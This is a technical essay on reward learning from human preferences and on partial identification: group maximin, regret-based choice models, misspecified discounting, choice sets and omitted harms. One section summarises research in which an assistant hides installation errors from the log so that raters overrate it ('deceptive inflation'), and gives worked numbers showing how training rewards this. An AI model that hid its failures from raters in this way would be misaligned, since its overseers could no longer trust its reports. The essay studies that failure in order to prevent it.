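$$\min_{u} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u(x,y)] - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right\},$$

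where $u$ ranges over the groups. The formula looks like maximin over a set of possible rewards, but here every reward in the set is somebody's true reward.

The difference matters in the choice between P, Q and R. If the program is unsure whether one person's weight $w$ is 1/3 or 0.6, it can ask them. But if half the users have a weight of 1/3 and the other half 0.6, they will still disagree after the program asks. R, the maximin choice, may then be a fair compromise, unless the program can give each group a different option. The reason for using maximin also changes, from guarding against a mistake to protecting the worst-off group. Maximin still depends on comparing the scales of different people's rewards, which their choices don't reveal.

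Both problems arise together when a group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment with film reviews in which the majority prefers positive text and the minority prefers concise text. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly when fewer than about 20 per cent of the labellers belonged to it. The method is meant to help the minority, but it had too few of their comparisons to learn their preferences.

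Mukherjee and colleagues therefore assume that all groups value mixtures of the same few traits. The program learns the traits from everybody's comparisons and each group's mixture from that group's own. Each group's confidence set then shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whereas in MaxMin-RLHF it shrinks only as that group's own data grows. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this method raised win rates by up to 20 per cent over MaxMin-RLHF. The theory assumes linear rewards, logit choice within each group and a known group for every labeller. If a minority cares about something that none of the shared traits captures, comparisons from the majority can't help the program learn it.

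## Where human choices break the assumptions behind the set

Like most of the methods described so far, Mukherjee and colleagues' method treats every answer as a logit choice based on a fixed reward. It also assumes that labellers add up the rewards in what they are shown, see everything that happened, and consider every option. Methods that learn from sequences of decisions usually also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate.

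If one of these assumptions is false and the program relies on it, its set may leave out the true reward, and more data will only make its estimate of the wrong set more precise. Replacing it with a weaker or more accurate assumption keeps the true reward in the set, but may make the set much wider than the original model suggested.

### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

Comparisons often show two short clips of behaviour, such as a few seconds of driving. The standard model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were. They measure this by the clip's regret, which is the amount by which its actions reduce the best return still available. When outcomes are certain and there is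 no discounting,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return the person could still get from state $s$.

One of the paper's illustrations compares two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5, a crash has a reward of −50 and everything else has a reward of 0. The total rewards are then 0 and −5, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the first clip. But that clip has a regret of 50, because the driver could have stopped safely at the start and can no longer avoid the crash. The second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best outcome still possible.

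Most people would presumably prefer the second clip. A program that assumes noiseless choices based on total reward would infer that scraping a wall is at least as good as not touching it. It would therefore discard the true reward, under which scraping is worse.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a game in which a van crosses a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move loses 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. They taught online workers these values as sums of money, then asked each worker to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the true reward, they could compare it with the reward a program inferred.

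The regret model predicted people's answers better than the total-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Pure guessing gives 0.69. The regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57 per cent, and the total-reward model about 54 per cent. Both leave most of the variation unexplained, so the regret model is only a somewhat better approximation.

Despite the standard model's error, programs using either model always learned a nearly optimal policy for the game when they had about 180 answers or more. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model succeeded more often. These results include a second round of comparisons that the researchers collected solely to help the standard model. Without that round, the standard model produced policies worse than acting at random.

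The two models agree when people compare single chatbot replies, since both replies start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. They can differ when people compare parts of a longer task, such as an hour of work by a software agent.

### Teaching people to fit the model

The set can also be too wide even when people follow the standard model exactly. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a goal quickly, so each step has a reward of −1. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish these rewards, because both clips gain the same total. Adding a constant was harmless in the earlier examples because the robot couldn't control how long the task lasted. Knox and colleagues proved that comparisons based on regret always identify the optimal policies, given unlimited answers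 about every pair of clips.

A researcher could try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the same kind of delivery game, kept the reward fixed, and tried to make people's answers fit either a model based on total reward or one based on regret. The table shows whether the answers fitted the intended model significantly better than a control group's answers did.

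| Intervention | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's total or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Displaying the numbers requires already knowing the reward, so only the other three interventions could work in practice. Rewording the question is the easiest of these. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

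In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither reworded question had a significant effect in the intended direction. One, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider how much a clip had improved their prospects, including through luck, but it significantly moved answers towards regret.

People trained to add up rewards did so when answering, but a program learned worse policies from their answers than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity left by comparisons of total reward. The training made the choice model more accurate, but many reward functions still fit the answers because the answers were uninformative.

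In the test with two games, untrained people's choices fit the regret model better than trained people's choices fit the total-reward model. The researchers suspect that the regret training failed to carry over because calculating regret tired people out. These experiments show that wording and training can matter, but with nine or ten people per group, they give only a rough idea of how much.

### Failures that raters cannot see

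People can also judge only what they observe. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an assistant that installs software while a human rater reads the log. The assistant first installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. It can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater then can't tell from it whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it.

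Suppose the drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A failed installation costs 5, and hiding the failure costs another 1. Installation succeeds half the time. When the log is silent about CUDA, raters think there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 per cent chance that the assistant stopped after the drivers. They therefore value a silent log at

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (1 - 6) = 0.4.$$

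| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True expected return | Expected return as raters judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Stops | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Standard training assumes that raters see everything, so the assistant learns to suppress errors. It would stop learning this only if raters suspected a hidden failure behind more than 83 per cent of silent logs.

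The true reward is outside the identified set here. If raters saw everything, their logit choices would determine the return of every sequence of events up to a constant. The program treats them as if they did, so it calculates that a hidden failure is worth 4.4 more than a visible one, when it is really worth 1 less. Even with unlimited comparisons, the program would give the same wrong figure, and so would every model in an ensemble of reward models trained on them.

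Suspicion can cause a different error. If installation rarely succeeds, the assistant should stop after the drivers. But very suspicious raters penalise the lack of log output when it stops, so the assistant attempts the installation to leave a visible record. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", meaning that the assistant accepts a worse outcome to stop people underestimating its performance. They call the first error "deceptive inflation". They proved that when raters' observations depend only on what happened, without random noise, any worse policy that results from training under partial observation shows at least one of these errors.

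A program that knew exactly what raters believe could correct for it. The true return would then be in the set, but other returns might be too. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so raters' choices reveal only an average of the two cases. Suppose raters think that 90 per cent of successes happened with normal logging. Returns of 11 for both kinds of success fit their choices, and so do 10 with normal logging and 20 with errors suppressed, because

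$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 20 = 11.$$

Under the second pair, the best policy is again to suppress errors.

A conservative rule could help here. If the program could assume that the two kinds of success differ by at most 10, normal logging would guarantee an expected return of 3, while suppressing errors could give −1.5 or less. Maximin would then choose normal logging. Lang and colleagues suggest studying conservative methods of this kind in future research.

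They also ran a small simulation with artificial raters, in which standard training failed in all four cases. A program given the raters' beliefs found the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the set still contained misleading returns. If the raters' beliefs leave no such ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But real people's beliefs are hard to specify and differ between raters.

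Sometimes the program is the one with incomplete information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that has access to a user's words but not their goals or mood. The paper's program estimates the hidden state from past observations, using a learned model of how that state changes, and then fits a reward to people's comparisons.

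They prove a bound on the error in the fitted reward. One part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Another part comes from mistakes about the hidden state, and extra comparisons don't directly reduce it. If $\epsilon$ measures the average size of those mistakes, the first part falls to the level of the second after a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $1/\epsilon$. Beyond that, a better model of the hidden state would tighten the bound more than extra comparisons would.

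This affects how wide a conservative program's confidence set should be. If mistakes about the hidden state have shifted the estimate, Zhu and colleagues' set will eventually exclude the true reward as it shrinks. Adding Zolnouri and Cayci's second term would keep the set wide enough if their other assumptions hold, including logit choice and a reward that is linear in known features.

### Options that people never considered

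A choice reveals a preference only over the options that the person considered. In the two-feature example, someone with $w = 0.7$ may pick (1, 5) because they overlooked (3, 2), which again misleads a program that assumes optimal choice. This is more likely with demonstrations, because nobody considers every trajectory they could have produced.

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021) studied 111,890 American households that bought car collision insurance from one company between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the part of any claim it would pay itself, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. A higher deductible meant a lower premium.

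The $200 option was almost never a good choice. Moving from $100 to $200 reduced the premium by the same amount, $x$, as moving from $200 to $250. Let $\mu$ be the probability of a claim. For a household that cares only about average cost, $200 beats $100 if $x$ is more than $100\mu$, and beats $250 if $x$ is less than $50\mu$. These conditions can't both hold, whatever the household believes about its chance of a claim. Reasonable levels of risk aversion hardly change this.

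Yet 15.2 per cent of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. The usual logit models predict that people choose a better option more often than a worse one, so they can't explain this pattern if everyone considered all five options. The pattern is easy to explain if some households never considered the better option, perhaps because the sales agent didn't quote it.

Barseghyan and colleagues therefore assumed only that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles. They did not restrict which ones, or how these might depend on the household's attitude to risk. From a household's choice, one can then infer only that the chosen deductible is among its best three. Even so, they found that at most 24 per cent of households could have been choosing from all five.

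The next table shows what different assumptions imply about risk aversion. It gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average risk premium, the amount above the expected loss that a household would pay to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

| Assumption about the deductibles considered | Average risk premium |
|---|---|
| At least three, selected in any way | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, with all sets of the same size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
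| At least three, with a separate probability for each deductible | $211 to $216 |

The last two rows look far more precise, but they contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. The second row's model is inconsistent with the data, because it implies more risk aversion among the least cautious quarter of households than the weaker assumption allows. An analyst using only that model would have reported a range two dollars wide.

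Avoiding this mistake produces the wide range in the first row, but that range is still informative. At its lower end, households are much less afraid of risk than earlier studies suggested. For example, Cohen and Einav's study of Israeli car insurance estimated an average premium of $267.

To get these results, Barseghyan and colleagues assume that households maximise expected utility and that their risk aversion follows a particular formula. A household that looked at all five deductibles and followed a rule of thumb, such as avoiding the lowest and highest, might also choose $200. The bounds remained informative when the researchers allowed for moderate random noise in households' valuations. But when the noise had a standard deviation of half the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the choices were consistent with nobody being risk averse.

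An analyst can weaken the assumption only so far. If every household might have considered only one deductible, the analyst could learn nothing about a household's preferences from its choice.

### People who change their minds as time passes

The $\gamma^t$ weighting used so far is called exponential discounting. Experiments on human choice generally fit hyperbolic discounting better, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1 + kt)$. This weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so people may make a plan and abandon it when the time comes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership.

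Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home is worth 0. With $k = 1$, the value of the whole plan before buying is

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

so the person buys. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1,$$

so they go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

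If someone pays for a membership and never uses it, a program that assumes exponential discounting and optimal choice will infer that buying must be worth at least 0 in itself. This excludes the true reward of −1 from the set.

Using the right discount function puts the true reward back in the set, but it may leave the best policy unclear. Suppose the person follows a logit version of this behaviour, in which they compare actions by their value at the time and assume that they will stick to their plan. A second person, who chooses in the same way, gets 1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and nothing from its benefits. Before buying, the best plan is worth 1 to both people, and afterwards exercising is worth −1 to both, so their choice frequencies are identical.

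The first person's best plan, judged before the purchase, is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth 1, while buying it and going home is worth −1. The second person's best plan is to buy it and go home, which is worth 1, while buying it and exercising is worth 0.5. An assistant that saw only their choices couldn't tell whether to encourage exercise. Exponential discounting would rule this out, because the same choice frequencies would show which plan was best.

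Skalse and Abate prove that even with unlimited data and a correct model of how a non-exponential discounter behaves, inverse reinforcement learning usually can't identify the right optimal policy. The right policy is also hard to define, because the person deciding whether to buy the membership disagrees with the same person once they hold it. They might keep to the original plan, abandon it, or foresee that they will abandon it and never buy, and a program has to assume which kind of person it is watching.

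### Whether there is one stable reward to find

All the cases so far have a fixed reward that the program could in principle recover. The rewording experiments cast doubt on this, because people who had learned the same reward gave different answers when the questions were worded differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which annotators changed their answers when they learned that they would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. The researchers suggest treating comparisons as survey responses, which depend partly on the survey. Lang and colleagues mention another model, in which a rater's answers depend on an unobserved, changing internal state, such as mood.

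Fitting a single reward to a mixed population can also give a result that describes nobody. Suppose 70 per cent of labellers slightly prefer short replies, by 1 point, and 30 per cent strongly prefer long ones, by 5 points. If everyone follows logit choice with $\beta = 1$, the share of answers that favour the short reply is

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 \approx 0.514.$$

A program that assumes one shared reward infers that short replies are better by about 0.06. If the two groups' points are comparable, short replies would leave people 0.8 points worse off on average. The inferred reward doesn't match either group's reward or the average of the two, and collecting more answers would only make the estimate of 0.06 more precise. The minority's strong preference has little influence because even a labeller who almost always picks the long reply gives only one answer per comparison.

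A program could instead allow for several types of labeller, as economists do when they treat a population as a mixture of rankings. But comparisons between two options may not reveal the mixture. Suppose labellers compare short, medium and long replies and split evenly on every pair. Half might prefer shorter replies and half longer ones, so nobody likes the medium reply best. Or all six rankings might be equally common, so a third of labellers like the medium reply best.

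If each labeller makes only one comparison, no number of labellers can distinguish these populations. Both are in the identified set, so the program hasn't excluded the true one, but it can't determine whether anyone likes the medium reply best. Asking each person to rank all three replies would show whether anyone does.

Even a single person may have no complete ranking. Knox and colleagues let workers answer "same" or "can't tell", counted "same" as an even split, and discarded "can't tell". The distinction matters if a person can't say whether P = (12, 0) or Q = (0, 9) from the earlier example is better. A program that treats this as a tie infers that $w$ is exactly 3/7, which shrinks the interval from 1/3 to 0.6 to a point.

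Offering a slightly better version of P, such as (12.5, 0), would test that inference. Someone whose weight really was 3/7 would choose it, but someone who couldn't compare the two features might still be unable to decide, even though they would choose (12.5, 0) over P. No single weight explains that pattern. The interval might describe this person better than any single weight in it, but then no member of the set is the true reward.

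## What happens when the true reward is outside the set

The program inferred from two choices that $w$ lies between 1/3 and 0.6 by assuming that the person chose optimally both times. Suppose their true weight is 0.2. Picking (1, 5) over (3, 2) was then correct, but picking (4, 1) over (2, 2) was a mistake, because at this weight (4, 1) is worth 1.6 and (2, 2) is worth 2. The program still infers from the mistake that $w$ is at least 1/3, so its set excludes the true weight.

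When the program has to choose outright among P = (12, 0), Q = (0, 9) and R = (4.5, 4.5), minimax regret selects P, whose regret is at most 2 for any reward in the set. If the true reward is outside the set, at $w = 0.2$, P is worth 2.4 and Q is worth 7.2, so the person loses 4.8.

If rewards are linear in the features, the size of the broken promise depends on how far outside the set the truth lies. Let $\theta$ be the true weights, $\theta'$ the nearest weights in the set, $B$ the promised maximum regret, and $D$ the largest distance between the feature totals of any two available policies. Then

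$$\text{regret}_\theta(\pi) \leq B + \|\theta - \theta'\|\, D.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 4.83, just above the actual loss. A true reward just outside the set therefore does limited harm unless the options are extreme, and it may do none. If the true weight were 0.7, just outside the other end of the interval, P would still be the best option. But the program can't use this formula to correct its guarantee, because it has no information that the true reward is outside its set.

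More evidence of the same kind can make things worse. Suppose the person next picks (5, 0) over (0, 7), a mistake that gives them 4.6 less reward. This choice fits only weights of at least 7/12, about 0.583. They then pick (6, 0) over (0, 14), which gives them 10 less reward and fits only weights of at least 0.7.

| Choices observed | Weights that fit | Promised largest regret of P | Actual regret of P |
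|---|---|---|---|
| The first two | 1/3 to 0.6 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Also (5, 0) over (0, 7) | 0.583 to 0.6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Also (6, 0) over (0, 14) | None | None | 4.8 |

After the third choice the interval is a sixteenth of its former width, and P dominates both Q and R. A program that asked questions until its largest regret reached zero would stop here and conclude that P was optimal. The two smaller mistakes only increase the program's confidence. The set becomes empty, which shows that an assumption has failed, only after the last and largest mistake.

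### Misleadingly small sets

Econometricians have studied the general form of this problem. Molinari, following Manski, distinguishes non-refutable assumptions from refutable ones. A non-refutable assumption can shrink the identified set but never empty it, so no data can show that it is false. One is the pollster's assumption that people who refused to answer have the same tastes as those who answered. A refutable assumption can empty the set if it is false. The assumption that people choose optimally with a fixed weight is refutable, but as the example shows, the set may not become empty for a long time even if the assumption is false.

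Molinari describes how a false assumption can make a set far too small, a danger that Maria Ponomareva and Elie Tamer pointed out in 2011. Suppose a survey records savings only in broad brackets, and the data show that average monthly savings are between \$0 and \$400 at age 30, \$400 and \$800 at age 50, and \$0 and \$400 at age 70. A researcher assumes that average savings follow a straight line as people age. On a straight line, the figure at 50 is the average of the figures at 30 and 70, so it can't exceed \$400. Only one line fits, with savings of \$400 at every age. The estimate looks perfectly precise, even though the true averages might be \$100, \$700 and \$100. If the range at age 50 started at \$401, no line would fit and the researcher would notice the problem.

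*Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (Kaido and Molinari, 2024) lists three dangers of using a set when the model may be wrong. The set may be too small or empty. A confidence set may contain the quantity of interest much less often than its stated 95 per cent. Readers may also assume that a narrow result means the data are informative.

Testing whether the set is empty is an obvious but weak precaution. According to Andrews and Kwon, in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, such tests have low power against a range of wrong models, meaning they often fail to detect them. Stoye (2021), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, adds that for a single unknown with an upper and a lower bound, the best available test only checks whether the usual confidence interval is empty. It does not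 detect when the interval is misleadingly short, which Stoye considers arguably the worse problem.

### Larger sets that contradict each other

Kline and Tamer advise using a larger set when the exact one is hard to derive. Kédagni, Li and Mourifié show in *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) that this can go badly wrong if the assumptions are false.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users prefer short replies, and assumes that the share is the same in two countries. Many users don't answer its survey, so the data put the share between 10 and 30 per cent in one country and between 60 and 80 per cent in the other. No single share fits both, so the exact set is empty.

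With many countries, an analyst might simplify by averaging the bounds across them, which normally gives a larger and safer set. Equal weights give 35 to 55 per cent, and weighting the first country nine to one gives 15 to 35 per cent. An analyst who uses both averages concludes that the share is exactly 35 per cent, the only value in both ranges. Weighting the second country nine to one gives 55 to 75 per cent, so a colleague who combines that average with the equally weighted one concludes that the share is exactly 55 per cent. Both believe they have been cautious, but Kédagni and colleagues proved that when bounds cross like this, a suitable choice of weights can produce any single answer inside the gap, here between 30 and 60 per cent.

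Their remedy is to find every way of dropping just enough assumptions to make the rest consistent, and take the union of the resulting sets. In the two-feature example, the program could treat the optimality of each of the four choices as a separate assumption. Dropping the assumption about the last choice leaves the interval from 0.583 to 0.6, and dropping the one about the first leaves 0.7 to 1. The union still excludes 0.2, and P is the best option throughout the union.

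The remedy fails here because three of the person's four choices were mistakes in the same direction, and the one correct choice is among the candidates for removal. The remedy works when at least one of the consistent groups of assumptions is true. This is plausible if mistakes are rare and unrelated, but less plausible if the same bias affects most of someone's choices.

### When a wrong choice model is harmless

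A program can have the wrong choice model and still learn a useful reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out exactly when this happens. To measure how different two rewards are, they remove potential shaping and other changes that never affect the ranking of policies, scale what is left of each reward to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. This measure is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in reverse.

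Let $f$ be the choice model that the program assumes and $g$ the way the person really chooses, both of which turn a reward into a policy. If $f$ is logit choice, the program's answer is sure to be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth if and only if

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for every reward } R,$$

where $t$ changes each reward by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. In other words, a person with any given reward must behave exactly like a logit chooser whose reward is nearly the same.

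A wrong value of the reliability $\beta$ satisfies this condition. If the person's $\beta$ is 2 and the program assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large, but the ranking of policies stays the same. The only error is that the program reports twice the true regret.

Errors in the discount factor are much more dangerous. Suppose a traveller's left road leads to a town that is worth 1,000 on arrival, and driving the road costs them 899 in effort. The right road is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left road is worth $0.9 \times 1{,}000 - 899 = 1$, so a logit chooser with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73 per cent of the time. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 keeps only those rewards for which

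$$0.91 \times \text{town} - \text{road cost} = 1.$$

The true values give 11, so the set excludes them. If the program has the town's value of 1,000 from other evidence, it calculates that the road costs 909.

Now a taxi service opens that takes as long as driving and costs the traveller 905. The program assigns a value of 5 to the taxi, 1 to the left road and 0 to the right road, so it books the taxi. But the taxi is worth −5 to the traveller, the worst of the three options. Choices reveal only the small difference between two large numbers, and a slight error in the discount factor has its full effect on one of those numbers.

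Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen with any error in the discount factor, however small, in any environment where actions matter. For some rewards, the distance between the true reward and the program's answer comes arbitrarily close to 0.5 or exceeds it. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised rewards. They proved the same for errors in the transition probabilities. For example, a ferry trip to one of two islands worth 1,000 and −998 is worth 1 on average at even odds, but nearly 21 if the chance of reaching the better island is 51 per cent.

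Rewards with almost opposite rankings can also produce almost identical policies. Skalse and Abate showed this for any choice model in which policies vary smoothly with rewards, including logit choice. Under logit choice, someone who values one option 0.01 more than another picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. Confusing these two people does little harm if they are nearly indifferent, but it could do much more if they have strong preferences and choose very unreliably. We can't tell from their choices which is the case.

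These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Limiting the size of rewards would rule out many of them. If no reward in the taxi example could exceed 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the value of the trip by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the class of rewards in a way like this, but point out that the true reward must then belong to the restricted class.

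Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They too found that small, carefully designed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also proved that if the likelihood is strongly log-concave, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the choice model. Strong log-concavity roughly means that the observed behaviour becomes sharply less probable as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one.

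Skalse and Abate doubt that this helps much in practice. Hong and co-authors don't establish when the condition holds, and they assume that a single reward fits best, whereas with most real data a whole set fits equally well. They also measure error by the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. That distance is very small between rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action, which lead to opposite choices, and large between rewards of 1 and 100, which may lead to the same choice.

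Experiments suggest that better models of human choice are still useful. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and co-authors that tested many models of human bias. Wrong models could cause large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The kind of mistake also matters. Skalse and Abate report that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, showed that misjudging which options a person considered can be catastrophic.

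### Why behaviour alone can't identify the mistakes

The person in the example might have a weight of 0.2 and have made three mistakes in the four choices, or a weight of either 0.59 or 0.8 and have made one. The choices alone don't show which of them were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is completely general. They describe behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any rule for turning a reward into a policy:

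$$\pi = p(R).$$

The planner, which maps a reward to a policy, includes all of the person's biases. For every reward, some planner produces the observed policy, since a planner can ignore the reward. A program that rules out no planners therefore has every reward in its set. Watching the person in more environments doesn't shrink the set, because for every reward some planner still reproduces the person's behaviour in all of them. It does help with the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning.

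Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify their true reward. Simplicity doesn't separate a reward from its negative, and it favours explanations that reveal nothing about what the person wants. One such explanation pairs a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Writing down this pair takes only a description of the person's behaviour and a short fixed instruction. The same is true of a zero reward with a planner that ignores it. No pair can be much shorter, because any pair that generates the behaviour is also a description of it. The true pair may well be longer, since it has to specify the person's aims and biases separately.

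Critics have objected that, by the same argument, simplicity would be no guide to the laws of nature, because physicists split their observations into laws and initial conditions, and equally artificial splits are possible there. One reply is that simplicity can be a good guide to what people will do without being a guide to what they want, because the shortest way to predict behaviour need not mention wants at all. This doesn't matter for forecasting, but it does for a program that acts on someone's behalf, since it has to know what that person wants.

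Others reply by looking for evidence beyond ordinary behaviour. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would settle the matter. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't, unless it came with a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function would contain the missing assumptions.

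A more practical idea is to learn someone's biases on tasks where their reward is known, then use that knowledge on tasks where it isn't. This requires the person to have the same biases on both kinds of task. In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-authors tried learning the choice model and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that they ran into significant practical difficulties.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies in full only to a program that allows every planner, and all working methods restrict the planners in some way. The theorem still limits how far these methods can usefully weaken their assumptions about how people choose, because assumptions weak enough to guarantee that the set contains the true reward may also admit every other reward.

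### Harms that the reward leaves out

Even a person who never makes a mistake can have a reward outside the set if the program has left out something they care about. Suppose P also causes a kind of damage that none of the options in the observed choices involved. The true reward subtracts a cost $c$ when the program takes P:

$$r = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2 - c\,x_3,$$

where $x_3$ is 1 for P and 0 for everything else. The observed choices fit every value of $c$ equally well. A program that considers only $x_1$ and $x_2$ has in effect assumed that $c$ is 0. It takes P and promises a regret of at most 2. If $w = 1/3$ and $c = 10$, P is worth −6, Q is worth 6, and the person loses 12.

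The program does better if its designer lists the damage and allows the penalty for it to be anything from 0 to 10. The largest regrets are then 12 for P, 3.6 for Q and 2.7 for R, so the minimax-regret choice changes from P to R. Any upper limit above 0.7 leads to the same choice, so the designer needn't know the range precisely. However, the guaranteed limit on regret rises from 2 to 2.7, and the program misses a better option if the damage turns out not to matter.

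To steer the program away from P, the designer needs to know that the damage is bad and that P causes it. If the unfamiliar feature could be worth anything from −10 to 10, choosing Q or R could mean missing a large benefit. The largest regrets become 12 for P, 13.6 for Q and 12.7 for R, so the program again chooses P. It also chooses P if every option might have its own hidden cost of up to 10, because that adds 10 to all three regrets and leaves their order unchanged. In both cases, allowing for something missing makes the guaranteed limit on regret much weaker without improving the choice.

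A designer can't list a harm that nobody has thought of. Manski says explicitly that decision theory starts from a list of what might be true, which covers the "known unknowns", and does not try to address possibilities missing from that list. He quotes an earlier version of this worry from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that many other hypotheses may be equally possible but "our minds are unfitted to conceive" them.

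The harm an omission can do depends partly on how hard the program optimises. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found conditions under which optimising any reward that lacks one relevant attribute ends in catastrophe. Neth replied in 2026 that real substitutes for human values may instead respond to every attribute, but in a simpler way than people do.

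Cross and colleagues show that including every attribute isn't enough either. Their example is a program that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, with a reward that correctly includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the trade-off between them is wrong, which is the same kind of error as a wrong $w$, the program may serve as many meals as possible regardless of satisfaction. In general, it could end up at any outcome where one attribute can't improve without another getting worse, including the one of these that people like least.

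Another of their examples is a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. A program that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause it. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and a wrong value for just one of them could also lead to a crash.

One response is to plan for the worst case over every reward that differs from the program's own at no more than one setting. In the junction with two switches, that set contains the true values, so the guarantee is valid. But each setting is worth 0 under some reward in the set, so maximin ranks them all equally. If the program may randomise, its best guarantee is 0.565, from a lottery that picks the crash 28 per cent of the time. The set gives no reason to doubt the program's value for the crash more than its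 value for any other setting.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only that catastrophic rewards can pass a test of agreement, not how likely training is to produce such a reward. They expect the most natural rewards that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values.

### What it costs to allow for mistakes

The simplest repair for a wrong choice model is to add a tolerance, as Huang and colleagues do for their demonstrators. The program then keeps every weight under which each chosen option was worse than the alternative by at most a fixed amount. The next table applies this to the person whose weight is 0.2. The last two columns give the maximum regret the program calculates and the person's actual regret.

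| Choices observed | Tolerance | Weights kept | Program takes | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 0 | 1/3 to 0.6 | P | 2 | 4.8 |
| First two | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.68 | R | 3.66 | 2.7 |
| First three | 0 | 0.583 to 0.6 | P | 0 | 4.8 |
| First three | 0.4 | 0.55 to 0.68 | P | 0 | 4.8 |
| First three | 4.6 | 0.2 to 1 | P | 4.8 | 4.8 |

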